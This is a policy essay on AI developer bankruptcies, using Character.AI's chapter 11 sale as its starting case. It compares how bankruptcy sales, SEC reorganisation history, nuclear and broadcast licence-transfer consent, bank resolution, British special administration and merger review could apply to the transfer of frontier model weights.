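On 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked Judge Shannon to postpone the 7 December sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). At the rate Character.AI was losing money before it filed, a week would cost about $2 million, or roughly a twelfth of the winning cash bid, though its costs may be lower now that Disney pays most of the staff. The form contract gave bidders an exit date of 17 December. If Smirks and Pangs kept that term, a hearing on 14 December would leave three days to complete the sale.

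### Who would have to obey Kentucky and Pennsylvania

The form of the two deals matters most for the states that have already sued. Kentucky filed its case in January 2026, the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky accuses Character.AI of putting engagement before children's safety. Pennsylvania sued in May to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals. One had claimed to be a psychiatrist and given a false licence number.

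Both states object to how Character.AI runs its service, but Disney is not buying the service, so an order to change it would not require Disney to change anything. Disney would get tools for building its own products, and if those products broke the law, a state would probably have to bring a new case. The sale order should not prevent that, since a buyer stays responsible for its own conduct. The federal appeals court that covers New York ruled this way in 2016 in *Motors Liquidation*, a case about General Motors' bankruptcy, but the decision does not bind a Delaware court.

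The old company would remain responsible for its past conduct, but it would no longer have the platform, so an injunction against it would achieve little. It would also be short of money. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million when it filed, according to IBTimes UK, while the two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash. Any penalties Kentucky won would compete with other claims for that money.

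Smirks and Pangs would run the service that the two states are suing over. Kentucky has asked for an injunction that also covers Character.AI's successors and assigns. According to National Law Review, whether the injunction would bind the new owner depends on its wording, the governing law and the buyer's relationship to the old company. Children could sign up again even if the under-18 accounts are left behind. Mills has warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits for minors.

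The states do not need the old injunction to bind the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, if the judge writes the limits for minors into the sale order as the buyer's duties. If he refuses, they can still sue the company under state law for what it does after closing, though by then it would already have the adult users' chats.

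## How public standing in bankruptcy was cut back

The attorneys general in the Character.AI case had to argue for a say at each stage. By contrast, from 1938 to 1978, Chapter X of the Chandler Act gave the SEC a fixed role in the reorganisation of large companies. A judge could not approve a plan for a company with more than $3 million of debt without first sending it to the SEC for a report. Probably no other American agency has had a larger formal role in bankruptcy plans, except in industries with their own regulators, such as the railways.

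Congress was reacting to the receiverships through which railways and other large companies had reorganised since the nineteenth century. *A New Deal for Corporate Bankruptcy* (Lubben, 2025) describes the failure of the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway, the largest of the 1920s. A banker and a lawyer wrote the plan at a hotel before the case began, when the investors' committee that supposedly proposed it did not yet exist. The SEC, founded in 1934, studied such cases and described insiders running the process for their own benefit, an account that McKenzie calls "a betrayal story" in *Bankruptcy and the future of aggregate litigation*. Douglas (1937), an SEC commissioner who soon became its chairman, said the proposed law would give "investors, labor, creditors, and others" a chance to be heard.

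### The SEC's part in a Chapter X case

If a company owed $250,000 or more, the judge had to appoint a trustee with no ties to it. The trustee investigated the old management, invited proposals from creditors and shareholders, and drew up a plan. After a hearing, the judge could send the SEC any plan that seemed worth pursuing, and had to do so if the debts exceeded $3 million, roughly $70 million in today's money. Section 172 of the Act, quoted in *Philadelphia Co. v. Securities and Exchange Com'n*, made the SEC's report on the plan "advisory only".

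The judge could disregard the report, but creditors and shareholders received it, or a summary, with the plan and the judge's opinion before they voted. A plan needed the support of two-thirds of each affected class of creditors, by value, so criticism from a federal agency could lead to its defeat.

The SEC could also take part in the whole case if the judge agreed, and had to do so if the judge asked. Douglas (1938), in *The Functions of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Corporate Reorganization Proceedings*, explained that it could not veto a plan, hold its own hearings, collect a fee from the company's estate or appeal. He presented this subordinate position as an advantage because it reduced the risk of delay. The agency stationed lawyers, accountants and analysts in its regional offices solely to work on these cases.

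### Companies that filed under Chapter XI instead

The same Act contained Chapter XI, which Congress intended for small businesses that needed to settle with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. The managers usually stayed in charge, only the company could propose a plan, and no independent party had to study it. The SEC had no assigned role. But Congress set no size limit, and the federal appeals court in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Crumpton Builders Inc* found no formula in the statute for choosing between the two chapters.

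The company's lawyers therefore made the first choice of chapter when they filed. As Lubben points out, almost nobody inside a company wanted to use Chapter X, because a trustee would supervise the managers and the trustee's lawyers would replace the company's own.

The SEC challenged this practice in the case of United States Realty, a listed property company with about 7,000 shareholders. In May 1939 the company filed under Chapter XI to reduce its obligations on $3.7 million of mortgage certificates held by about 900 people. The SEC asked the court to dismiss the case. An appeals court ruled that the SEC should not have been allowed to intervene, because no statute authorised it to do so and it had no special interest in the case.

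In *SEC v. United States Realty & Improvement Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the SEC could intervene to protect its own public duties, even with no money at stake, and could appeal if it lost. The odd result was that the SEC could appeal over which chapter applied, but once it had won and the case was in Chapter X, it could not appeal over the plan.

An AI safety agency asking a bankruptcy judge for permission to intervene could cite *United States Realty*, but it would have difficulty relying on the case. Congress had given the SEC specific duties in Chapter X, and a Chapter XI filing would have prevented the SEC from performing them, whereas no AI agency has comparable duties in chapter 11.

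The victory also left the SEC without a clearer rule. A 1940 bill in Congress would have closed Chapter XI to any company with 100 or more holders of one class of its securities. A House committee thought the change desirable but dropped it because the Court's decision meant it was no longer urgent, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. American Trailer Rentals Co* (1965). Without that rule, the SEC spent the following decades arguing about individual companies.

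In 1952 Congress wrote the SEC's right to seek dismissal into the statute. But the same act exempted Chapter XI plans from the rule that shareholders could keep nothing until creditors had received full value for their claims. Owners could now keep their shares while creditors took a loss, which gave large companies another reason to choose Chapter XI.

In *General Stores* (1956), the SEC asked for a fixed rule that publicly owned companies belonged in Chapter X. General Stores had more than 7,000 shareholders but no publicly held debt. The Supreme Court agreed that this company could not use Chapter XI but refused to adopt the rule. It said the choice of chapter depended on "the needs to be served", not on a company's size.

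*American Trailer Rentals* was a much clearer case for supervision. The company had sold 5,866 trailers to hundreds of small investors for about $3.6 million and leased them back. It had never made a profit, some investors had paid for trailers that nobody built, and at least one manager had misappropriated funds. Under its Chapter XI plan, the investors would have exchanged their trailers for shares in a new company.

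Even so, the lower courts refused to move the case to Chapter X. The Supreme Court reversed them in January 1965, about two years after the company filed. It held that Chapter X was the general rule for publicly held debt, with narrow exceptions. The company had objected that Chapter X would take too much time and money, but the Court attributed this objection to managers' natural preference for "speed and economy" over "thoroughness and disinterestedness".

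The SEC had won all three cases, but it still had to notice each unsuitable filing, ask the court to dismiss it and perhaps defend the result on appeal. According to Lubben, one judge had warned in 1963 that these disputes were taking up resources the SEC could have used for other bankruptcy work. Forman, an appeals judge, described one such dispute in which 26 companies challenged a January 1968 order granting the SEC's motion. In 1975 the retailer W.T. Grant filed under Chapter XI with more than $1 billion of debt and thousands of small shareholders.

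### Delay, cost and the end of the reports

Critics complained that the SEC took too long to comment on plans because it had too few staff. The agency hesitated to hire more, since the number of bankruptcies rose and fell with the economy. Critics also said that judges appointed their friends as trustees, and doubted that an outsider could run a large business.

Jerome Frank, then a member of the SEC, replied in 1941 that the agency had not substantially delayed cases and had sped some up. He was defending his own agency, but its critics had interests too, since lawyers could earn more under Chapter XI. Lubben thinks that lawyers and other insiders exaggerated the faults of Chapter X, and that the problems with trustees and the SEC were largely solvable.

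By the 1970s, the SEC took an active part in only some of the cases open to it. An SEC speaker had said in 1961 that it had too few accountants, lawyers and analysts to join every Chapter X case. Companies filed an average of 127 such cases a year between 1965 and 1975, by Lubben's count. The SEC (1979) reported entering six new ones in fiscal 1978. If filings were still near that average, it joined about one in twenty.

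The figure understates the SEC's workload, because cases lasted for years. The SEC took part in 118 cases that year, involving companies with about $5.7 billion of assets. It stayed out of many others because they mainly concerned banks and suppliers, which could protect their own interests. The $3 million threshold had not changed since 1938, although prices had more than quadrupled, so judges had to send the SEC plans for ever smaller companies.

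When Congress rewrote bankruptcy law in 1978, the House wanted one set of rules for all companies, while the Senate wanted extra rules for public companies, including a trustee. The House largely prevailed. The new chapter 11 left managers in charge and ended the SEC's reports, although the agency kept a right to be heard.

The Senate did obtain one safeguard. If a company has more than $5 million of certain unsecured debts, the court must appoint an examiner to investigate it when the US Trustee or a party in interest asks. A judge refused the US Trustee's request in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but an appeals court ruled in January 2024, 14 months after FTX had filed, that the appointment was mandatory. Lubben notes that a judge can still weaken a mandatory examiner by allowing only a tiny budget. The $5 million threshold also excludes debts for goods and services,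 so a developer that mainly owed money for rented computing power might not reach it.

The SEC narrowed its own role further in the mid-1980s, concentrating on securities law and generally leaving the economic terms of plans to the parties. It still reviews disclosures to investors and can ask for a committee to represent shareholders, but it does not produce an independent report on every large plan.

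Lubben would bring back much of Chapter X for large public companies, but not the SEC's role. He would have an independent trustee comment on the plan, because he sees little benefit in giving that work to an understaffed agency. This is a good argument against simply copying the 1938 model for AI. But a trustee who understands corporate finance may know little about securing model weights, so someone else would have to supply that expertise.

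### Sales that settle the outcome before a plan

A Chapter X plan had to go through a trustee's investigation, a hearing, an SEC report in large cases, and a vote. A company in chapter 11 can instead sell its business under section 363 and use the plan mainly to divide the proceeds. By the time creditors vote, the buyer may have been running the business for months.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Two days later, it asked for approval to sell its North American brokerage business to Barclays, and Judge James Peck approved the sale shortly after midnight on 20 September. Anyone who wanted to oppose it had about two days to prepare. There was a real reason to hurry, since a brokerage loses customers and staff very quickly once its owner fails.

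Over the weekend before the sale closed on 22 September, the parties finished a letter changing some of the sale's terms, which they never submitted to Judge Peck for separate approval. Lehman's estate later tried to recover billions of dollars from Barclays. In 2011 Peck found that the parties had not given him all the relevant information at the hearing, but he refused to reopen the sale order because he would have approved the deal anyway.

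The carmaker Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April 2009 with a government-financed sale already arranged. Fiat could withdraw from the deal if the sale had not closed by 15 June. A new company would buy most of the business for $2 billion, which would go to lenders owed $6.9 billion. A health-care trust for retired workers would receive 55% of the new company.

Three Indiana public funds, which held about $42 million of the loans, objected. They argued that the sale was in effect a reorganisation plan, carried out without the creditor vote that a plan requires. The judge approved the sale on 31 May, 31 days after the filing. An appeals court affirmed the decision on 5 June, the Supreme Court declined to block the sale on 9 June, and it closed the next day.

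A plan can move even faster than a sale if creditors vote on it before the company files. The department-store chain Belk won approval of its plan in 2021 within about a day of filing. By comparison, Character.AI's original timetable allowed 56 days from filing to the sale hearing.

### Appeals that come too late

Speed also weakens the right to appeal, because section 363(m) shields most sales once they have closed. In *MOAC Mall Holdings v. Transform Holdco* (2023), the Supreme Court slightly softened this rule's effect.

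Transform had bought most of the retailer Sears out of bankruptcy, including the right to choose who would take over its leases. The owner of the Mall of America objected to the transfer of one lease and asked the bankruptcy judge to put the transfer on hold. The judge refused, partly because Transform had said it would not use section 363(m) to defeat an appeal. But after the mall's owner won its appeal, Transform argued that the section took away the court's power to hear the case.

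The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Section 363(m) limits what a successful appeal can do to a sale, but it does not stop a court from hearing the appeal, and a buyer can waive its protection. An agency could therefore ask a buyer of model weights to do so before closing, but a buyer in a hurry would have little reason to agree. Even if the buyer agreed, an order to return the weights might not recover every copy.

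To get a stay of the sale instead, the agency would normally have to ask the bankruptcy judge who approved it, and then a higher court if the judge refused. Courts consider the appeal's chance of success, the harm to each side and the public interest. They can also require a bond to cover losses from the delay. Federal agencies don't have to post one, but a state might have to, and the bond could be very large for a frontier developer.

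Under a doctrine known as *equitable mootness*, appeals courts may decline to disturb a bankruptcy plan that the company has already largely carried out. In the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, judges ask whether relief would fatally scramble the plan or significantly harm people who had reasonably relied on it. The doctrine comes from court decisions, not the Bankruptcy Code. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that appeals court, criticised it in a 1996 dissent.

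It protects people outside the dispute, such as investors who bought shares in the reorganised company. It also gives a company a strong incentive to carry out a contested plan before an appeals court can rule.

### How the US Trustee stopped Purdue Pharma's plan

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. Under its plan, members of the Sackler family, who owned the company, would pay billions of dollars. In return, the court would protect them from opioid lawsuits, including those by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. The US Trustee argued that the Bankruptcy Code did not allow this.

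The bankruptcy judge confirmed Purdue Pharma's plan in September 2021, but a district judge overturned it that December. Eight states and the District of Columbia had opposed the plan until 2022, when the Sacklers offered at least $1.175 billion more. An appeals court reinstated the plan in May 2023. The US Trustee then took the case to the Supreme Court, which rejected the plan by five votes to four in June 2024.

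The US Trustee had no financial claim that Purdue or the Sacklers could settle. It could also appeal, which the SEC could not do when it objected to a Chapter X plan. The states had joined the case as creditors, and it was reasonable for them to accept more money for treating addiction. An AI regulator that entered a bankruptcy through an unpaid penalty would be in a similar position.

But Chrysler's opponents had a right to appeal too, and they also reached the Supreme Court. The timetables were very different.

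| Case | Filed | Judge's approval | Days between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's sale to Barclays | 15 September 2008 | 20 September 2008 | 5 | Closed two days later |
| Chrysler's sale | 30 April 2009 | 31 May 2009 | 31 | Closed ten days later |
| Purdue's plan | 15 September 2019 | 17 September 2021 | 733 | Never took effect |

Purdue had not carried out its plan when the district judge overturned it. After the appeals court revived the plan, the Supreme Court put it on hold while considering the case. Chrysler's opponents failed to get a long enough stay. In December 2009 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision against them as moot, but by then the new Chrysler had been operating for six months.

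Courts were probably more willing to wait for Purdue because it could keep running during the appeal, whereas Chrysler depended on government money and a buyer that could withdraw. A frontier developer that was running out of cash and losing researchers could resemble Chrysler, and it would make that argument to the judge.

The delay in Purdue's case hurt victims, who had to wait for a replacement for a plan that more than 95% of voting creditors had supported. A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan, worth about $7.4 billion, in November 2025, more than four years after the first approval. The new plan offered more money than the old one, but the US Trustee could not have promised that when it appealed.

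The US Trustee's appeal also raised a legal question that a higher court could decide for itself, which was whether the Code allowed the releases. An agency that appealed a sale of model weights because it thought the buyer careless would usually be disputing the bankruptcy judge's view of the evidence, to which appeals courts give considerable deference. Its appeal would be much stronger if a statute set minimum security requirements for the buyer and the judge had approved the sale without applying them.

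## Prior approval of licence transfers, and special insolvency regimes

When the law makes an agency's consent a condition of a deal, the agency can block the deal by withholding consent, without having to win a stay or an appeal. Congress has given a few agencies this power through licensing. If a company needs a licence to operate, and the licence cannot pass to a new owner without the agency's consent, the buyer must wait for that consent even after a bankruptcy judge approves the sale.

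### Nuclear plants

Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act bans the transfer of a nuclear licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers*, most transfers are indirect, meaning that ownership changes higher up the corporate chain, usually through a merger between large companies.

The U.S. Code allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consent to a mortgage on a nuclear plant, but courts may enforce the mortgage only subject to the agency's safety and security rules. A lender that uses the debt it is owed to bid for an AI developer's model weights in a section 363 bankruptcy sale faces no such check.

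An application to transfer a nuclear plant's licence must give as much information about the new owner's identity, skills and finances as an application for a new licence, according to *Transfer of licenses* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. It must also explain the deal and its purpose. If a court has awarded the plant to someone, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask for a certified copy of the order, but that person still needs the agency's consent.

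The NRC then asks whether the new owner is qualified and whether the transfer is otherwise lawful. If the operator changes, the depth of the technical review depends on how many of the plant's existing staff will stay. Unless the buyer is a regulated utility, the NRC also compares its expected revenue with five years of projected operating costs. Every buyer must show that it can pay to dismantle the plant one day.

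Regulators often attach conditions to their consent. When AmerGen, a company half owned by British Energy, took over a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999, the NRC required that the American half-owner keep control of safety decisions and that US citizens make them. The agency has since relaxed its stance on foreign owners, and in April 2026 it issued a rule loosening the restrictions, as Morgan Lewis reports.

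Outsiders can comment on an application or ask for a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) created an informal hearing procedure for licence transfers, in which the commissioners normally presided. Under the eCFR's *Procedures for Hearings on License Transfer Applications*, an oral hearing was supposed to start within 65 days of the decision to hold one. Only the presiding officer could question witnesses, and opponents could not subpoena them.

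The staff could approve a transfer before the hearing. An opponent had five days to apply for a suspension of the approval, in no more than ten pages. If the opponent later won the hearing, the commissioners could rescind the approval. Such a hearing would come too late for model weights, because a buyer could copy them at once.

The NRC has abolished this separate procedure. For cases announced since 3 December 2026, a licensing board presides instead of the commissioners and must meet shorter deadlines for deciding who gets a hearing, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Licence transfers still require consent.

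### Broadcast and radio licences

The FCC, which licenses broadcasters and other users of the airwaves, applies a similar rule under section 310(d) of the Communications Act. Like the nuclear rule, it covers voluntary and involuntary transfers, both direct and indirect. The parties apply for an "assignment" if the licence moves to another company, or a "transfer of control" if the licence holder stays the same but its owners change.

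The FCC announces the transfer application and normally cannot grant it for at least 30 days. Under the U.S. Code, this wait does not apply if the transfer is involuntary or does not substantially change who is in control, but the FCC must still consent. A broadcaster that enters chapter 11 under its existing managers can therefore get approval quickly. The fuller review comes at the end of the case, when creditors or a buyer take over.

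This review can take much longer than the court process. The radio company Audacy filed for chapter 11 in January 2024, and the judge confirmed its plan 44 days later. Audacy then waited more than seven months for FCC approval to emerge from bankruptcy under its new owners.

Under the U.S. Code's *License ownership restrictions*, the FCC may approve a licence transfer only if it serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The FCC must assess the buyer as if it were applying for a new licence, but may not consider whether someone else would serve the public better. An AI regulator under the same restriction could reject an auction winner, but not merely because the second-highest bidder was safer.

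Opponents can file a petition to deny the application. If the petition raises a serious dispute about the facts, the FCC must hold a hearing, and the delay alone can end the deal. In February 2023 FCC staff ordered a hearing on the investment firm Standard General's proposed purchase of the television company Tegna. Standard General's financing expired in May and the parties abandoned the deal, although the FCC had never refused consent.

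A test as broad as the public interest also lets officials bargain over matters that have little to do with the licence. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. An AI agency with a similarly broad test could use its power to approve a sale to influence what a model tells its users about politics. The NRC's narrower test, whether the buyer is qualified, leaves less room for this.

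### When silence means consent

The rule for banks is weaker, because a buyer may go ahead if the regulator doesn't object within the notice period. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank must give its federal regulator 60 days' written notice. Control generally means 25% of a class of voting shares, but regulators may presume it at 10%. The regulator can extend the period, and can object because of the buyer's finances, competence or integrity.

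Registered arms makers must give the State Department 60 days' notice before a sale to a foreign buyer, under 22 CFR 122.4. This requirement is weaker still, because it does not let the department refuse the sale. Officials who object to the buyer must use other laws, such as foreign-investment screening.

| What changes hands | What the parties must do | What the authority considers | If the authority does nothing |
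|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | Apply for consent | Whether the buyer is qualified and the transfer lawful | The transfer cannot happen |
| Broadcast or radio licence | Apply for consent | The public interest | The transfer cannot happen |
| Control of a bank | Give 60 days' notice | The buyer's finances, competence and integrity, among other things | The deal may close |
| Arms maker, to a foreign buyer | Give 60 days' notice | No set test | The deal may close |

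The effect of a regulator's silence, shown in the last column, would matter a great deal to a new AI agency with few staff. A rushed agency would let deals through unexamined if silence meant consent, but treating silence as refusal could leave a failing developer without an owner while its money ran out and its researchers left.

Arms makers also need permission to share controlled technical data with foreigners, whoever owns the company. This requirement may suit model weights better than a rule about ownership, because it applies to each copy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind it.

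### NextWave and the unpaid licences

Bankruptcy limits an agency's power to take a licence away. In 1996 NextWave won 63 mobile-phone licences at FCC auctions with bids of about $4.7 billion, which it could pay in instalments. The value of such licences then fell, NextWave could not raise the money, and it filed for chapter 11 in 1998. The licences provided for automatic cancellation if a payment was missed, so the FCC declared them cancelled and auctioned the spectrum again in 2001, for far more than NextWave had bid.

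Section 525(a) of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court held, with only Justice Breyer dissenting, that this section barred the FCC from cancelling NextWave's licences over missed payments on their purchase price. The FCC argued that it had cancelled them for a regulatory reason, to protect its auction system. The Court considered that motive irrelevant because the missed payments had triggered the cancellation.

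After the decision, the FCC still controlled who could acquire the licences. When NextWave sold some of them to the phone company Cingular for $1.4 billion, it needed the agency's consent. Section 525(a) also leaves an agency free to revoke a licence because its holder is dangerous. An AI statute that cancelled a developer's licence for an unpaid fine could conflict with *NextWave*, but one that cancelled it for failing to secure the model weights should not.

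### Two energy regulators in one bankruptcy

FirstEnergy Solutions, an Ohio power company, filed for chapter 11 with its nuclear subsidiaries on 31 March 2018. The NRC had licensed their four reactors, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had approved some of the company's contracts to buy electricity.

Under the reorganisation plan, the reactors would go to a new holding company owned by certain creditors and the new managers. The old companies applied for the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 26 April 2019, before the new companies had names. The NRC's *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2019) records that the old companies added to the application six times and that an environmental group asked for a hearing in July.

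The bankruptcy judge confirmed the plan on 16 October, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not consent until 2 December. The NRC required proof of insurance and a trust agreement to deal with a shortfall at one reactor. A hearing request was still pending, so the NRC reserved the right to rescind or change its approval. The review took just over seven months, even though the applicants proposed no changes to how the plants ran. The new owners needed consent again when they sold the reactors to the power company Vistra. The NRC's *Order Approving Direct and Indirect Transfer of Licenses* gave that consent.

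FERC had a much harder time in the bankruptcy of FirstEnergy Solutions, which wanted to escape renewable energy contracts that it said were costing it $46 million a year, along with a share in some fossil-fuel plants. Chapter 11 lets a company reject burdensome contracts, which counts as a breach and lets the other side claim damages. The day after filing for bankruptcy, the company sued to stop FERC from interfering. The bankruptcy judge forbade FERC to take any action on the contracts, including holding a hearing, and let the company reject them because they were bad for its business.

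The company argued that it could not afford to wait for FERC to hold a hearing, or to appeal if FERC then ordered it to keep paying. It also said that no consumer would lose electricity, because the contracts supplied only about 0.2% of the regional market in 2017.

Ten days after the NRC's order, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *In re FirstEnergy Solutions Corp.* (2019). It held that the bankruptcy judge had jurisdiction to decide whether the company could reject the contracts, but that his injunction against FERC went too far and his business test was too limited. Troutman Energy Report's *Sixth Circuit Holds That Bankruptcy Courts Must Permit FERC Participation* (2019) quotes the court's description of his decision as "a rash and unnecessary overreach". Steptoe's *Sixth Circuit Takes Away FERC Primacy Over PPAs* explains that the judge had to consider the public interest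 and invite FERC's opinion, but did not have to follow that opinion. Appeals judge Richard Griffin partly dissented because he thought only FERC could change the contracts.

Courts elsewhere have divided authority between bankruptcy courts and FERC differently. In *Mirant* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Texas said that a bankruptcy judge could stop FERC from forcing a company to perform a rejected contract. In *Calpine* (2006), a New York district court decided that only FERC had authority over such contracts.

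The two agencies fared differently mainly because FERC was defending contracts it had already approved, which bankruptcy law expressly lets a company reject, whereas the creditors could not own the reactors without a new decision by the NRC. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department look more like the contracts FERC defended. If a court treated them as an ordinary contract with duties on both sides, Anthropic could ask to reject them in chapter 11. The department could argue from *FirstEnergy* that the judge must at least hear its view of the public interest, but that case concerned contracts over which Congress had given FERC specific authority. A statutory licence would put the department in a much stronger position.

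### Banks that the regulator closes

Licensing agencies usually wait for a company to bring them a deal, but when a bank is failing, the government starts the process. Banks cannot use chapter 11, although their parent companies can. The authority that chartered the bank closes it, normally before it runs out of money, and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC then controls the bank and can sell it without court approval. Federal law generally prevents courts from blocking what the FDIC does as receiver.

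California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023. By Monday the FDIC had moved the deposits to a temporary "bridge" bank, which it ran while looking for a buyer. It announced a sale to First Citizens two weeks later. This speed depended on specialist staff and an insurance fund that banks pay for. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the fund roughly $20 billion.

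After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also required the largest banking groups to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could fail without a disaster. A plan identifies the company's essential operations and what they depend on, such as staff, computer systems and contracts between subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can jointly reject a plan, and can restrict a company's growth if it does not fix the problems. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries until it had corrected its plan.

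The same law lets the FDIC take over a large financial group that is not itself a bank if the group's failure would threaten the financial system. For most such groups, the Federal Reserve and FDIC boards must each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. If the company objects, a court has 24 hours to decide whether the secretary acted arbitrarily. The government has never used this power, and it is unclear how well a court could review such a decision in one day.

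### Bulb and British special administration

Britain has a related approach for essential services such as energy, water and railways. A court appoints a *special administrator*, an insolvency specialist who must keep the service running as well as deal with creditors. For energy suppliers, only the government, or the regulator Ofgem with the government's consent, can apply to have one appointed. Anyone who wants to put a supplier into ordinary insolvency must first notify the government and Ofgem and wait at least 14 days, so that either can apply for a special administrator instead.

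Bulb was the first energy supplier to go through this process. It had around 1.6 million customers when soaring gas prices made it insolvent in November 2021. Ofgem normally transfers a failed supplier's customers to a competitor within days, but Bulb was too large for that. On 24 November the High Court appointed administrators from the advisory firm Teneo. Bulb's employees kept the business running, and the government lent it money to buy energy.

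The government decided that Bulb should not buy energy far in advance, which suppliers usually do to protect themselves from price rises. The decision exposed public funds to volatile energy prices. In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, put the cost at £6.5 billion.

A competitor, Octopus Energy, agreed to buy the business in October 2022, and the customers moved to Octopus on 20 December, almost 13 months after the court order. Three rival suppliers challenged the government's support for the sale in court and lost. Energy prices had fallen by then. In March 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the government had provided about £3 billion and expected to recover all but £246 million. The estimates changed so much because the bill depended on gas prices, which nobody running the process controlled.

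### Fitting these regimes to AI

A rule requiring consent to licence transfers can apply only if developers need a licence. The United States has no general licence for training or running a frontier model, though bills in Congress would create some form of approval. Earlier proposals focused more on developers' conduct than on their sale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), for example, discusses whether companies should need a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models.

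If a licence covered only the AI developer, the developer could sell a copy of a model's weights and keep the licence. The Atomic Energy Act avoids a similar gap by restricting transfers of both the plant's licence and the right to use nuclear material. An AI law could likewise require consent before anyone else receives the weights of a covered model.

Hiring would be harder to cover. Disney took most of Character.AI's staff before the company filed for bankruptcy, and no licence-transfer rule would have prevented this. The NRC's interest in whether existing staff will stay suggests a partial answer, which is to make competent staff a condition of holding the licence. A developer that lost its security team would then have to convince the agency that it could still protect its models, even if it had sold nothing.

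Special administration is meant for services that the public cannot do without for long. AI does not clearly qualify yet. Most chatbot users could switch to a competitor the same day, although a hospital or government department that had built its systems around one model might need months. If the model itself is dangerous, a safety agency may also want the service to stop.

A version for AI could therefore give the administrator a different main duty, to keep the weights secure until a suitable buyer appears or a court orders their destruction. This would probably cost much less than running the service, because the administrator could store the weights offline and stop paying for most of the developer's computing. But the business would lose its customers, and creditors would object.

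The administrator or agency would also have to be good at the work. Even the FDIC, with decades of experience handling failed banks, loses money on some of them. Teneo could rely on Bulb's staff to send out bills, but security engineers at a failing AI developer would have offers from its competitors. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test frontier models, but that is a different job from guarding a company's most valuable files for a year while bidders inspect them.

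Resolution plans would be the easiest part of a special insolvency regime to borrow, because a developer can write one while it is financially healthy and no agency has to seize anything. A useful plan would list where every copy of the weights is held and who is needed to secure them. It would also need to set aside enough money to retain those people for several months, since they would otherwise be among the first to leave.

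## Merger and investment review, and deals that avoid it

No American agency licenses frontier developers, but companies already have to report many AI deals to the government under merger and investment law. These laws cover ordinary, solvent companies, including developers that charity supervision and bankruptcy law don't reach. Companies usually file before the deal closes, while the seller still controls the weights.

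### The US premerger filing

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large acquisition must file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before closing. A deal above $535.5 million, the upper threshold for 2026 according to Lowenstein Sandler, requires a filing unless an exemption applies. For deals between the $133.9 million floor and that threshold, the requirement also depends on the size of the companies.

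The first waiting period is usually 30 days. If either agency wants to know more, it can issue a "second request", a large demand for documents and data. Once the parties have substantially complied, the agency has another 30 days to let the deal go ahead or ask a court to block it, according to Mondaq. In a section 363 sale, the first period is 15 days and the second is 10. Companies often need months to answer a second request, which delays the deal.

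A new FTC form that took effect on 10 February 2025 required written explanations and many more documents in the first merger filing. On 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule that introduced the form. Greenberg Traurig reports that the court found the FTC had not shown that the form was "necessary and appropriate" for detecting antitrust violations, or that its benefits justified its costs, which the agency estimated at three times those of the old form.

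*What's Old Is New Again* (Greenfield, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that an appeals court refused on 19 March to suspend that ruling. The old form therefore applies while the FTC's appeal continues, according to Squire Patton Boggs, although companies may still use the new one. The decision suggests that an agency could not simply add questions about model-weight security to the form and would very likely need a new statute.

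Federal merger filings are also confidential. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not share them even with state attorneys general. An AI safety agency would probably face the same restriction unless the parties waived confidentiality. In 2025 Washington and Colorado partly solved the problem for themselves by requiring some companies with a base or substantial sales in the state to send its attorney general a copy of the federal filing.

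### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It can also examine some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology or personal data, for example if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. Filing is mostly voluntary, but mandatory for some deals involving export-controlled technology or foreign governments.

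The committee has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit the deal. Most disputes end earlier, because the committee negotiates conditions or the parties abandon the deal. The committee can also review deals that closed without its clearance. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell the company, three years after that owner first bought a stake.

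Bankruptcy sales are also subject to review. When the battery maker A123 went bankrupt, the Chinese parts maker Wanxiang won the auction but still needed CFIUS clearance, which it got in early 2013.

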